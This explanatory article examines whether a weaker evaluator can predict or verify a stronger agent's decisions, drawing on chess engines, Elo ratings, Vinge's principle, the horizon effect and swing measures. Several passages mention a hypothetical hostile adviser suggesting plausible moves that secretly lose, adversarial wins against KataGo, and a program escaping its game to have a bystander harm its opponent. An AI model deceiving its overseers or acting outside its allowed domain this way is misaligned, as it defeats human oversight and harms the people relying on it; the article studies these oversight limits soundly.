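# Can a weaker evaluator anticipate or verify the decisions of a stronger AI agent?

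## What does it mean to judge a stronger agent?

Judging a stronger agent means assessing the decisions of a person or system that decides better than the judge does. Patients face this problem with surgeons, and users of artificial intelligence (AI) face it whenever a program is better than they are at the task they give it. The agent is the system that makes the decisions, and the evaluator is the person or program that judges them with limited skill, time or computation. "Stronger" means only that the agent makes better decisions than the evaluator in the domain at hand; it may perform poorly at everything else. Biswas (2015), in *Designing Intelligent Agents to Judge Intrinsic Quality of Human Decisions*, observed that research on judging the decisions of fallible people lags behind research on finding the best decisions.

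Suppose a club chess player is following a game in which one side is an engine, a program that searches possible continuations and gives each move a value. In a position that looks even, the engine moves a rook to a square where a bishop can take it. The player looks three or four moves ahead and finds no checkmate and nothing won in return for the rook. From the board alone, the player cannot tell whether the move begins an attack that makes up for the lost rook ten moves later or is a blunder by an engine set to a low level.

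### Four tasks

The player could be trying to do any of four things here, and it is easy to run them together.

*Predicting the decision* means naming the move before the engine plays it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a simple argument that a weaker evaluator cannot do this reliably. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always name Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move, and so would not be a weaker player.

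*Predicting the outcome* means saying who will win. This can be easy even when predicting the move is impossible. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, as Arbital points out, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions it could win. The club player can likewise bet on the engine without understanding the rook move. Predicting the move and predicting the outcome both count as anticipating, because both come before the event.

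*Verifying the decision* means determining whether a move is good after the engine has played it. The game's result is limited evidence, because an engine can play a poor move and still beat a weak opponent, or play a good move in a position that was already lost.

*Certifying the agent* means showing, to a stated standard, that the agent itself is safe to use, including when it makes new decisions in situations that nobody has listed. A good record is not enough to show this. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, reports that researchers trained a program to beat a superhuman version of KataGo, which plays the board game Go, and that it won 94 games out of 100. One of its tricks was to lure KataGo into passing too early. A person can learn a winning strategy of this kind and use it without a computer. These positions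 rarely occur in human games, so a long run of victories over people would be unlikely to expose the weakness.

### Moves, values and ratings in chess

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explains that because chess has no chance and no hidden information, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Strictly speaking, then, a move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. No one can apply this standard directly to most positions because there are too many variations to check. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side opens roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side has about 10^120 variations. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

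The branching set of all these continuations is the game tree, and one move by one side is a ply. Engines traditionally choose moves by minimax search. The program follows the tree for a certain number of plies and estimates the value of each position it reaches at the end, high if White stands well and low if Black does. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest value available and Black the lowest, until it has a value for each move in the current position. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the move worth +1.

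An engine's search depth is the number of plies it looks ahead. Seeing a forced mate in five moves takes nine plies, according to the documentation of Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human player. Modern engines do not examine everything within their stated depth, because they discard unpromising branches and follow forcing ones further. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply on average, so it sometimes overlooks a short mate that a plain minimax search would find.

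Chess engines express their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The traditional count, which Shannon used, makes a queen worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. On that count, the engine in the example has just given up five pawns' worth of material for a bishop's move. The unit is no longer tied as closely to material. Stockfish's developers used games between equally strong copies of the engine to work out that a value of +1.00 now means a 50 percent chance of winning. Chess websites, not the engine, add labels such as "brilliant" or "blunder" to moves afterwards.

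A decision is brilliant, in the sense that matters for an evaluator, if it is good but looks poor or goes unnoticed at the evaluator's own level. This label depends on the observer, since a move that baffles a club player may be routine to a grandmaster. A decision is mistaken if it is clearly worse than an available alternative, judged by the goal the agent had, regardless of the observer's level.

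Playing strength has its own scale, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the expected score *E* of the higher-rated player is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out this formula as part of the procedure that the American federation uses. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91 and a lead of 800 about 0.99. Put another way, every further 400 points multiply the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

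An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A score of 0.76 over a hundred games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 games between engines, and found it largely accurate. The formula ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 rating points among people and 39 among engines. When the ratings are far apart, human underdogs do somewhat better than the formula predicts and weaker engines do somewhat worse.

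On this scale, 2200 marks a master and only a few people have ever exceeded 2800, while many engines are well above 3000 even on cheap hardware. Biswas and Regan give these figures in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* to justify using engines as an "answer key" for human moves. They also connect search depth with strength, estimating that the Stockfish versions they used played at about 2650, plus or minus 50, when searching to depth 19. Such an answer key is itself an estimate from a limited search, but that hardly matters for judging a club player's moves.

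For very large rating gaps, the formula's prediction is only a calculation. It predicts that a player rated 1500 would score one point in about 100,000 games against an engine rated 3500, but nobody has played that match. According to Stockfish's documentation, it is almost impossible to place the engine on the human scale, because a person would first have to score at least a few wins and draws against it. Even a perfectly accurate rating would only summarise results over many games, so it would not explain the rook move.

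### False alarms and misses

Now suppose the player has to accept or reject the rook move. The move is either good or bad, so there are four cases.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Bad decision** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm is a good decision that the evaluator marks as a mistake. If the evaluator can overrule the agent, it loses the advantage of using a stronger agent when it acts on a false alarm. A miss is a mistake that the evaluator accepts as good. The resulting loss may be half a point in a tournament or much more in other settings.

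An evaluator can always eliminate either misses or false alarms by making more of the other. If it accepts every decision, it raises no false alarms but misses every mistake. Rejecting whatever looks odd catches more mistakes, but also rejects most of the brilliant decisions. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's worth. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, 5 of them mistaken. An evaluator that accepts them all gives 95 correct verdicts and catches no mistakes. A second evaluator that catches 4 of the 5 mistakes but also rejects 10 good decisions gives only 89 correct verdicts, and most of its rejections are wrong. Which evaluator is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

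The club player might decline to judge the rook move, and that would be the honest response. This option is open to a spectator, but less so to someone who must either let the move stand or replace it, because withholding judgement then amounts to accepting or rejecting the move by default.

### Good for the goal, safe for people

So far "good" has meant good for the agent's goal, which is different from safe. Chess can show the difference if the agent advises a player instead of playing. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes building two kinds of chess adviser, both far stronger than the person they advise. Friendly advisers are designed to help the person win and hostile ones to make the person lose, and the person does not know which kind is giving the advice.

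The hostile adviser's ideal suggestion is a move that looks sound but loses several moves later. Such a move is terrible for the person but excellent for the adviser's goal. The adviser's mistake would be to suggest a blunder that the person spotted at once. An evaluator who checks only how competently the agent pursues its goal will find nothing wrong, because a well-chosen step towards a harmful goal is not an error of decision quality. The paper is a proposal and reports no games, but it identifies a difficulty that does not depend on any experiment. The hostile adviser can repeat anything the friendly one would say, and the best move may look strange to a human, so strangeness alone does not expose the hostile adviser.

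An evaluator can also rule out some actions without being able to imagine everything a stronger agent might do. A novice facing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* remarks, that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice needs no skill at chess to know this, because the program can only output moves. In open-ended work, such as research or policy advice, no fixed list of options sets such a limit in advance. Even there, a lack of evidence that an agent is safe does not show that it is unsafe, meaning likely to cause serious harm.

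### How an evaluator can be limited

An evaluator may lack skill, time, computation or knowledge of facts, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. An Elo rating doesn't show these differences because it treats all weakness as one quantity.

Time is the easiest factor to isolate. Biswas and Regan compared games at normal speed, where players had at least 90 minutes, with the 2013 World Blitz Championship, where they had three minutes plus two seconds per move. The blitz players had an average rating of 2611, but judged by how they handled harder and easier positions, they performed like players rated below 2200, most often between 1800 and 2100. The figures below 2200 are extrapolated, because the lowest-rated group in the comparison was at 2200, but the loss is plainly large. It is also temporary, since these players regain their strength when they have more time.

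The club player would gain much less from more time. An extra hour would let the player examine more lines, but the player would still have to assess the position at the end of each one, and Shannon noted that stronger players assess positions better. Assessing positions well is part of skill, and so is knowing which lines deserve attention.

A weaker evaluator can sometimes predict a stronger agent's decisions by computing them, without having the agent's skill. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that one could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its calculations by hand. In principle this is right, given a copy of the program, and the person would not need to know how to play chess. In practice, if an engine evaluates a million positions per second, a clerk who needs one minute for each position would work without a break for almost two years to reproduce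 one second of its search. The clerk would then have the move but still not know why it was good. Stopping the calculation early could give a different move, because a move's value relative to its rivals can change as the search goes deeper, which Biswas and Regan call its swing.

More computation also doesn't always make up for a lack of judgement. The online discussion *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the example of fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has permanently shut the opponent out. A person can often see that such a position is a draw while the engine misjudges it. One contributor explains that better handling of fortresses has historically added too little strength to be worth the extra complexity. These are forum remarks, not measurements, but anyone with an engine can test them. They suggest that an evaluator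 who is far weaker overall may still judge a particular kind of position better.

An evaluator may also fail because it lacks relevant facts. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Even a very clever person with years to study the drawing might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because the design relies on physical regularities that nobody had yet discovered. Chess hardly ever puts an evaluator in this situation, because its rules are short and public, and everything that bears on the quality of a move can in principle be calculated from the board. Chess experiments can therefore vary skill, time and search depth with some precision, but they barely measure what an evaluator loses by not knowing the relevant facts.

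## Can a weaker evaluator predict what a stronger agent will do?

The idea that nobody can foresee the exact decisions of a better decision-maker came from a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about greater-than-human intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can state that a character is a genius, but still has to think of the genius's clever ideas. Arbital uses the name Vinge's Law for the rule that a fictional character cannot be smarter than its author.

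In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. This is now called Vinge's principle. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) traces the idea from fiction to forecasting. In 1993, Vinge wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, applied the idea to single decisions in a series of posts in October 2008, where he contrasted an intelligent agent's unpredictable actions with their predictable outcomes.

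### The argument in steps

For the club player and Deep Blue, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose the club player can name Deep Blue's move in every position, unaided and in the time that a game allows.
2. The player can then make each of those moves on the board.
3. Results in chess depend only on the moves, so the player would score as well as Deep Blue against any opponent.
4. But the player is weaker than Deep Blue, which means scoring worse.

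The last two steps contradict each other, so the supposition is false, and the player must name the wrong move in at least one position. Some wrong predictions are harmless. If Deep Blue picks one of two equally good moves and the player names the other, the player would lose nothing by playing it. Harmless errors can't explain the difference in strength, so the player's errors, taken together, must be bad enough to account for it, but the argument does not show how many there are.

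Even an equally strong player might not be able to predict Deep Blue, because two players of the same strength can choose different moves throughout a game. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often Stockfish, set to several strengths, chose the moves that people had played. They concluded that the way Stockfish's play changes with strength is largely unrelated to the way people's play does. Whether two players choose the same moves therefore depends on their style as well as their strength.

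Yampolskiy claims to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could also make them, and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The weak step in the proof is the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as the system must be equally smart. The clerk who carries out a chess engine's calculations by hand makes the engine's decisions without being any good at chess. The proof holds for a person limited to the same time and resources as the system, but it leaves open what someone with more time or a computer could predict. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can determine, for every possible program,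 whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Even so, anyone can find a particular engine's next move by running the engine.

The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* is subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. That claim leaves room for predicting some actions, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this requires the extra premise that nobody can call an agent safe without foreseeing each of its actions.

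Small domains are another exception, and the principle as Arbital states it already excludes them. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person also plays perfectly. No agent can be stronger than such an evaluator, so the argument does not apply. The evaluator may still fail to predict the exact move when several moves keep the draw, but those moves all lead to a draw between perfect players. Parts of chess are also small in this sense. Programmers have computed tables that give the exact value of every position with few pieces left, and a beginner with such a table can correctly judge any move an engine makes there.

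### How often a prediction is right

Chess data give some idea of how often strong human players could name a stronger engine's move. In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta compared the moves of players in world championship events since 2005 with the first choices of Rybka 3, then the best engine available. Over 9,020 moves from 134 games, the players made the engine's first choice about 57.5 percent of the time.

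These players were trying to win their games, not to predict Rybka's moves. The figure is still a fair guide to how well they would predict Rybka by simply naming the move they would play themselves. Someone who had studied Rybka's habits could presumably do better, and a club player using the same method would probably do worse.

A rate of 57.5 percent is far above chance in a game with about 30 legal moves, but a forecaster with that rate is very unlikely to predict a long sequence without error. If each prediction succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of predicting *n* moves in a row is *pⁿ*. For 40 moves at 57.5 percent, that is 0.575^40, or about one in four billion, although the forecaster would get 23 of the 40 moves right on average.

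| Chance of predicting one move | Expected number right out of 40 | Chance of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 23 | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 69.4% | 28 | about 1 in 2 million |
| 95% | 38 | about 13% |
| 99% | 39.6 | about 67% |

A forecaster would need to predict about 98.3 percent of individual moves correctly to have an even chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game.

The one-in-four-billion figure is sensitive to its assumption of independence. Some moves are forced, and matching an engine on a forced move proves nothing, as Regan and colleagues point out. If half the moves in a game were easy (95 percent) and half hard (20 percent), the average would still be 57.5 percent, but the chance of predicting all 40 correctly would drop to about one in 270 trillion. Easy moves may also cluster in particular games, which would raise the chance of a perfect game. If only one game in a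 thousand gave a forecaster a 95 percent chance on every move, the overall chance would rise to at least one in 7,800. The calculation is best read as an illustration of how quickly small failures add up.

Regan and colleagues built a model to deal with the differences between positions. It gives the probability that a player chooses the engine's *i*-th best move as

p_i = p_1^(exp((d_i/σ)^c))

where p_1 is the probability of the engine's first choice and d_i is how far the engine rates move *i* below that choice. The number σ is smaller for players who can tell finer differences apart, and *c* is larger for players who seldom blunder. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes p_1. If only two moves are worth considering and they are equally good, the player picks each with probability one half. If the second is worse by exactly σ, the chance of the first rises to about 67 percent.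 Prediction is therefore hardest where the best moves are close in value, and a wrong prediction there costs the least.

A player's rate of matching an engine's moves can reveal little about the player's strength. At Montreal in 1979, former world champion Anatoly Karpov had the lowest match rate in a field of ten, 49.9 percent, yet shared first place. By the model's figures, his positions were much less clear-cut than average. At the 2009 Aeroflot Open, the top seed lost quickly and accused his opponent of using the engine Rybka because the opponent's moves matched Rybka's. Closer analysis showed that the moves were fairly obvious, so the agreement was to be expected.

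### Predicting a search without searching

A forecaster could also learn to predict an engine from a very large number of its past evaluations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network this way in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion move values. The network learned to predict the winning percentage that Stockfish had given each move in a position. To choose a move, it rated each legal option once and picked the one with the highest rating, without explicitly working through any replies.

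On positions from 1,000 other games, the largest network, with 270 million parameters, picked Stockfish's first choice 69.4 percent of the time. About 15 percent of the test positions also occurred in the training games, but memorizing those positions cannot explain the result, because even if the network was right on all of them, it still matched Stockfish on at least 64 percent of the rest. This rate is not directly comparable with the 57.5 percent for championship players, because the positions and the engine were different.

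Vinge's argument implies that a better predictor should also be a better player, and that is what happened as the networks grew.

| Network size | Stockfish's move predicted | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 64.2% | 2007 |
| 136 million | 68.5% | 2224 |
| 270 million | 69.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish itself (50 ms per legal move) | 100% | 2706 |

These ratings come from a tournament among programs and are not comparable to human ratings. In blitz games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level. Although it predicted seven in ten of the moves of its teacher, Stockfish, its tournament rating was 407 points lower, which implies an expected score of only about 9 percent against Stockfish.

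The result shows that a network can learn much of what an engine finds by looking ahead. Stockfish calculated its values by searching several moves ahead, and training adjusted the network until it could approximate those values from features of the current position. In a speed test on opening positions, the network took 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds because it examined each legal move separately. But producing the training values beforehand took far more computation, which Ruoss and colleagues put at roughly 8,680 days of Stockfish analysis on a single machine.

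A network that plays without search may still look ahead, because it may carry out some steps of calculation as it processes a position through its layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total size fixed. The share of correct predictions was 51.5 percent with two layers and 61.6 percent with sixteen, but 32 layers brought no further gain. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) mention separate work on lookahead inside one of their earlier networks. How much of the skill comes from calculation rather than recognition remains unsettled.

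The stored judgement has gaps where exact calculation matters. In one game the network strongly favoured a capture that Stockfish rejected, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's. In most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. The network also relied on familiar positions. When Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest network play Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

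Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. In a side experiment, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long per move and trained a new network to predict each version. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2 percent at 50 milliseconds to 63.0 percent at half a second. This suggests that a predictor with enough examples can keep up with an improving agent. However, the experiment is a weak test of Yampolskiy's rule, because they did not report how much stronger the extra time made Stockfish and each network had learned from the version it had to predict.

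### When the result is easier to predict than the moves

Deep Blue's victory over a club player is easier to predict than its moves because many different games lead to it. If the club player finds an unexpected reply, the program picks a new move that still leads towards a win, so the surprise usually doesn't change the result. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. It depends on the agent's skill and not just on the observer's ignorance, since a player that picked its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer had assigned to them, would be equally hard to predict but unlikely to win.

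Physical systems can behave similarly without any skill. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find the detailed pattern is to run the whole process, but the large-scale behaviour follows simpler rules and can be forecast.

An evaluator can safely predict that the stronger side will win only when the starting position gives that side a fair chance. Chess players have long evened out unequal games by playing at odds, with the stronger player starting without one or more pieces. The blogger titotal, who estimated his own rating at about 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14 at Lichess's top level in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish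 gave up only a rook, he lost some 20 games before his first draw and needed about 30 more for his first win. Stockfish's moves were presumably about as hard for him to predict in each match, even though the likely winner changed with the missing pieces.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with search, now has versions made for odds games, including one that starts without its queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needs to be close to the level of an international master, a title that usually goes with a rating of about 2400, just to break even against this version in blitz. It had played almost 698,000 games by December 2025. A forecast that no engine could start without its queen and still beat a competent player would therefore also have been wrong.

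Stockfish is stronger than Leela in ordinary chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. At queen odds, how the engine models its opponent matters more than this difference in strength. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will find the best reply. Under that assumption, practically every move loses for a side that is a queen down, so the search gives little preference to a line full of traps over one that loses quietly.

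In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured the effect by having Leela play at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, Leela's results improved at first as it examined more positions, then got worse.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt, Joshi's method, searches for Leela's best moves in the usual way but handles the opponent's replies differently. It searches those replies normally until a position has received a set number of visits. After that, it selects replies in proportion to the visits each had received by then, even if deeper analysis shows that one of them is a blunder. Leela can therefore look further ahead while still allowing for human-like mistakes. A contributor to the online discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds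 and its creators* describes the practice opponent for the queen-odds version as a program that simulates a human master.

An evaluator who knew only that more computation makes an engine stronger would have predicted the ordinary-search column wrongly. Even top players misjudge these matches. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14 to 2 to Leela when it started without a knight. He later lost 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura had not expected to lose the rook match, and had thought the extra rook would help him more than it did.

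The time available to the human also changes the result. At rook odds in blitz, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 against some of the world's best grandmasters. In Jerusalem in November 2025, against weaker opponents who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Of the grandmasters and international masters who tried for the prize, only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, after the organisers had added a second per move to the time limit.

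A rating gap therefore predicts results well only when the conditions resemble those in which the players earned their ratings. Under other conditions, the evaluator needs to know what resources each side has and what the agent expects of its opponent.

### Options the evaluator cannot list

In all these games, the evaluator could list every legal move. A forecaster who knows only that a position has 20 legal moves can give each a 5 percent probability and be sure that the list includes the actual move. Prediction is harder when the evaluator can't list the agent's options. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when its possible strategies go beyond those the evaluator can survey.

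If a forecaster's list of the agent's options is incomplete, the forecast can fail even when every probability looks reasonable, because the agent may do something to which the forecaster gave no probability. The forecaster can set aside, say, 10 percent for "something else". That is a more honest way to report uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone prepare for the missing option.

Predicting plans in chess poses some of this difficulty. A person can list 30 possible moves but not the hundreds of trillions of sequences possible over the next ten plies, and an engine may choose a plan the person would never have considered. Greater intelligence is the classic reason a program surprises people, but Arbital points out that a program that is less competent overall may also surprise them by searching a part of a large domain that they find hard to explore.

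Whether the evaluator's list is complete also depends on where the agent can act. A person who plays perfect tic-tac-toe won't lose to any opponent that can act only on the board. Arbital's fanciful counterexample is a program that turns its circuits into a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player. A list of legal moves omits such actions because it covers only the game, while the machine running the program can affect the world outside it.

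Even then, an evaluator can make some predictions. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, however intelligent the agents in them are. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that the values of advanced agents would make their large-scale effects predictable if someone knows those values. Neither kind of prediction requires a list of the agent's options. Engineers need such predictions when they approve the design of a more capable successor without knowing its future actions, a problem that Arbital calls Vingean reflection. A harder case is strong uncontainability, in which the evaluator would not recognise the agent's solution as a good one even after seeing it, as with the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint.

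## Why can a good move look like a mistake to an evaluator with limited lookahead?

The club player watching the engine's rook move can see every relevant fact, unlike the 11th-century reader of the air-conditioner blueprint. But *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that nobody can judge a move from the current board alone. A player who calculates four plies ahead is in effect judging the position four plies later. If the rook has been lost by then and the attack has not yet arrived, the move looks like a blunder.

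### The horizon effect

Chess programs have had the same problem. When a program searches to a fixed depth and values the positions it reaches, anything that would happen even one ply later has no influence on the result. Hans Berliner called the resulting errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through the effect position by position.

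The crudest case is a program that looks one ply ahead and counts material. It will capture a rook with its queen because material is then equal, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programmers therefore added a quiescence search, which continues past the fixed depth, typically through captures only, until the position is quiet. This prevents the queen blunder but still allows subtler ones. Friedel (2020) retells one of Berliner's examples in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*.

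Black's pawns are about to win White's bishop on a4, and nothing can save it. A program searching three plies tries the retreat to b3, finds that Black's pawn advance to c4 traps the bishop there, and correctly counts it as lost. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5 first. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats to b3, and the three plies are used up. The advance to c4 would still win the bishop, but the quiescence search leaves it out because it is not a capture. The program therefore counts White as having lost a pawn instead of a bishop. On the next move the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to put off the loss again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until they had gone from being well ahead to a hopeless position.

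A short search can also make a program take a small gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can push a pawn that is close to promotion and win Black's knight for it. White can instead first make two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote the pawn to a queen without letting Black trade the knight for it. This larger gain lies beyond a three-ply search, so the program takes the knight.

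Sacrifices cause the most trouble for someone judging a stronger agent. Berliner gives a combination, played by a former world champion in a 20-game simultaneous exhibition, that begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in checkmate on the 19th ply. Chess programs in 1974 searched about five plies, and at that depth the move appears only to lose a queen. Yet Berliner believed that 99 percent of masters would solve the position, partly because the main line has few branches. A person's lookahead is therefore hard to state as a single number of plies, since someone who can follow a forced line for 19 plies may still overlook a quiet move on the third.

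An opponent can exploit a short search horizon. In 1983, Friedel tested commercial chess computers on an ending that White was bound to lose against correct play. The obvious move was to capture a knight, but Friedel, playing White, moved his king away, which he himself called nonsensical. The computer then gave up the pawns it needed to win, each time to postpone losing a knight it could not save, and the game was drawn. The king move loses to good replies, so a deeper search would not have vindicated it. It was the best practical choice only because Friedel knew how far his opponent could search.

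### Swing

Biswas and Regan found a way to put a number on how misleading a shallow search is about a particular move. They had Stockfish value every legal move at each depth *d* from 1 to a greatest depth *D*, which was 19. A move's shortfall at a given depth is the gap between its value and the highest value of any move at that depth. Because a pawn matters less when one side is already far ahead, they scaled the gap. If v_i,d is the value of move *i* at depth *d*, and v*_d is the highest value at that depth, the scaled shortfall is

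δ_i,d = ∫ dx / (1 + a|x|), from x = v_i,d to x = v*_d

with *a* set to 1. Suppose the values are in pawns. A move worth −1 when the best move is worth 0 has a scaled shortfall of ln 2, about 0.69. A move worth +5 when the best is worth +6 has a scaled shortfall of only ln(7/6), about 0.15, although it also gives away one pawn.

The swing of a move compares its shortfall at each depth with its shortfall at the greatest depth and adds up the differences:

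sw(m_i) = Σ (δ_i,d − δ_i,D), over d = 1, 2, …, D

Here are two invented moves with their scaled shortfalls over five depths.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +9 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −11 |

The sacrifice ends with no shortfall, so its swing is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9. The trap ends with a shortfall of 3, so its swing is −3 − 3 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −11. An evaluator who stops at any depth from 1 to 4 prefers another move to the sacrifice and raises a false alarm. One who stops at depth 1, 2 or 3 finds nothing better than the trap and accepts it, which is a miss. At depth 4 the evaluator sees that the trap is inferior but underestimates the error.

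At depth 4 the two moves have the same shortfall, so an evaluator who forgives a shortfall of 1 will accept both, and a strict one will reject both. The evaluator can distinguish them only by how their shortfalls change as the search deepens. The sacrifice's shortfall has been shrinking, while the trap's has just begun to grow.

Swing does not measure how good a move is. An obvious blunder with a shortfall of 3 at every depth has a swing of 0, and so does an obvious best move with no shortfall at any depth. Swing also grows with the number of depths at which the move is misjudged. A best move with a shortfall of 3 only at depth 1 has a swing of 3, but if the shortfall stays at 3 through depth 4, the swing is 12.

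### How often strong players miss these moves

Biswas and Regan then counted how often people had played the engine's best move and grouped the cases by that move's swing. Their main data set was tournament games from 2006 to 2009 in which both players had ratings close to the same round number. They added games from the 2013 World Blitz Championship for comparison.

| Players | Swing below 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Highest group |
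|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2700 | 72% | 45% | 35% | 33% | 29% |
| Rated 2200 | 62% | 35% | 28% | 24% | 21% |
| World Blitz | 60% | 32% | 26% | 21% | 18% |

For players rated 2700, the share fell from 72% (2,823 of 3,927 moves) in the lowest-swing group to 29% (208 of 708) in the highest. For players rated 2200, it fell from 62% (4,954 of 7,967) to 21% (220 of 1,025). In the highest-swing group, the players rated 500 points higher were therefore ahead by only 8 percentage points, and they did far worse than the 2200 players did on low-swing moves. The paper describes the highest group as swings from 4 to 5, but it probably includes larger swings too, because the five groups together cover as many moves as the paper's other breakdowns.

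A player may pass over a move without judging it bad, because they never considered it or preferred another move of nearly the same value. Positions that contain high-swing moves may also be harder for other reasons. Biswas and Regan made a comparison that helps address these doubts, using moves that the engine rated equal best at its greatest depth. In 28,782 such cases, the move that the engine listed first had an average swing of 1.27 and the second had 1.99. Earlier studies had found that players chose the first about 58 percent of the time and the second about 42 percent. Players never saw the engine's list, and the moves were equally good by its deepest evaluation, so the preference fits the idea that people favour the move whose merits show up sooner.

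The answer key may sometimes be wrong. The engine's estimated rating was about 2650, which made it some 450 points stronger than the 2200 players but no stronger than the 2700 players. In the 500 high-swing cases where a 2700 player chose a different move, the player may sometimes have seen further than the engine. The engine's ranking of moves had also changed most with depth in these cases, so a longer search might have changed it again.

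Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, avoided this problem by studying chess endings with at most six pieces, for which tables give the exact result of every move. They examined about 227 million choices by nearly 250,000 experienced Lichess players. They measured complexity by the length of the path to checkmate when the losing side resists as long as possible. Lengthening a winning move's path by two steps in the game tree lowered the share of players choosing it by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points, a fall of 10 to 24 percent from the average. Players chose losing moves more often when the defeat was further off.

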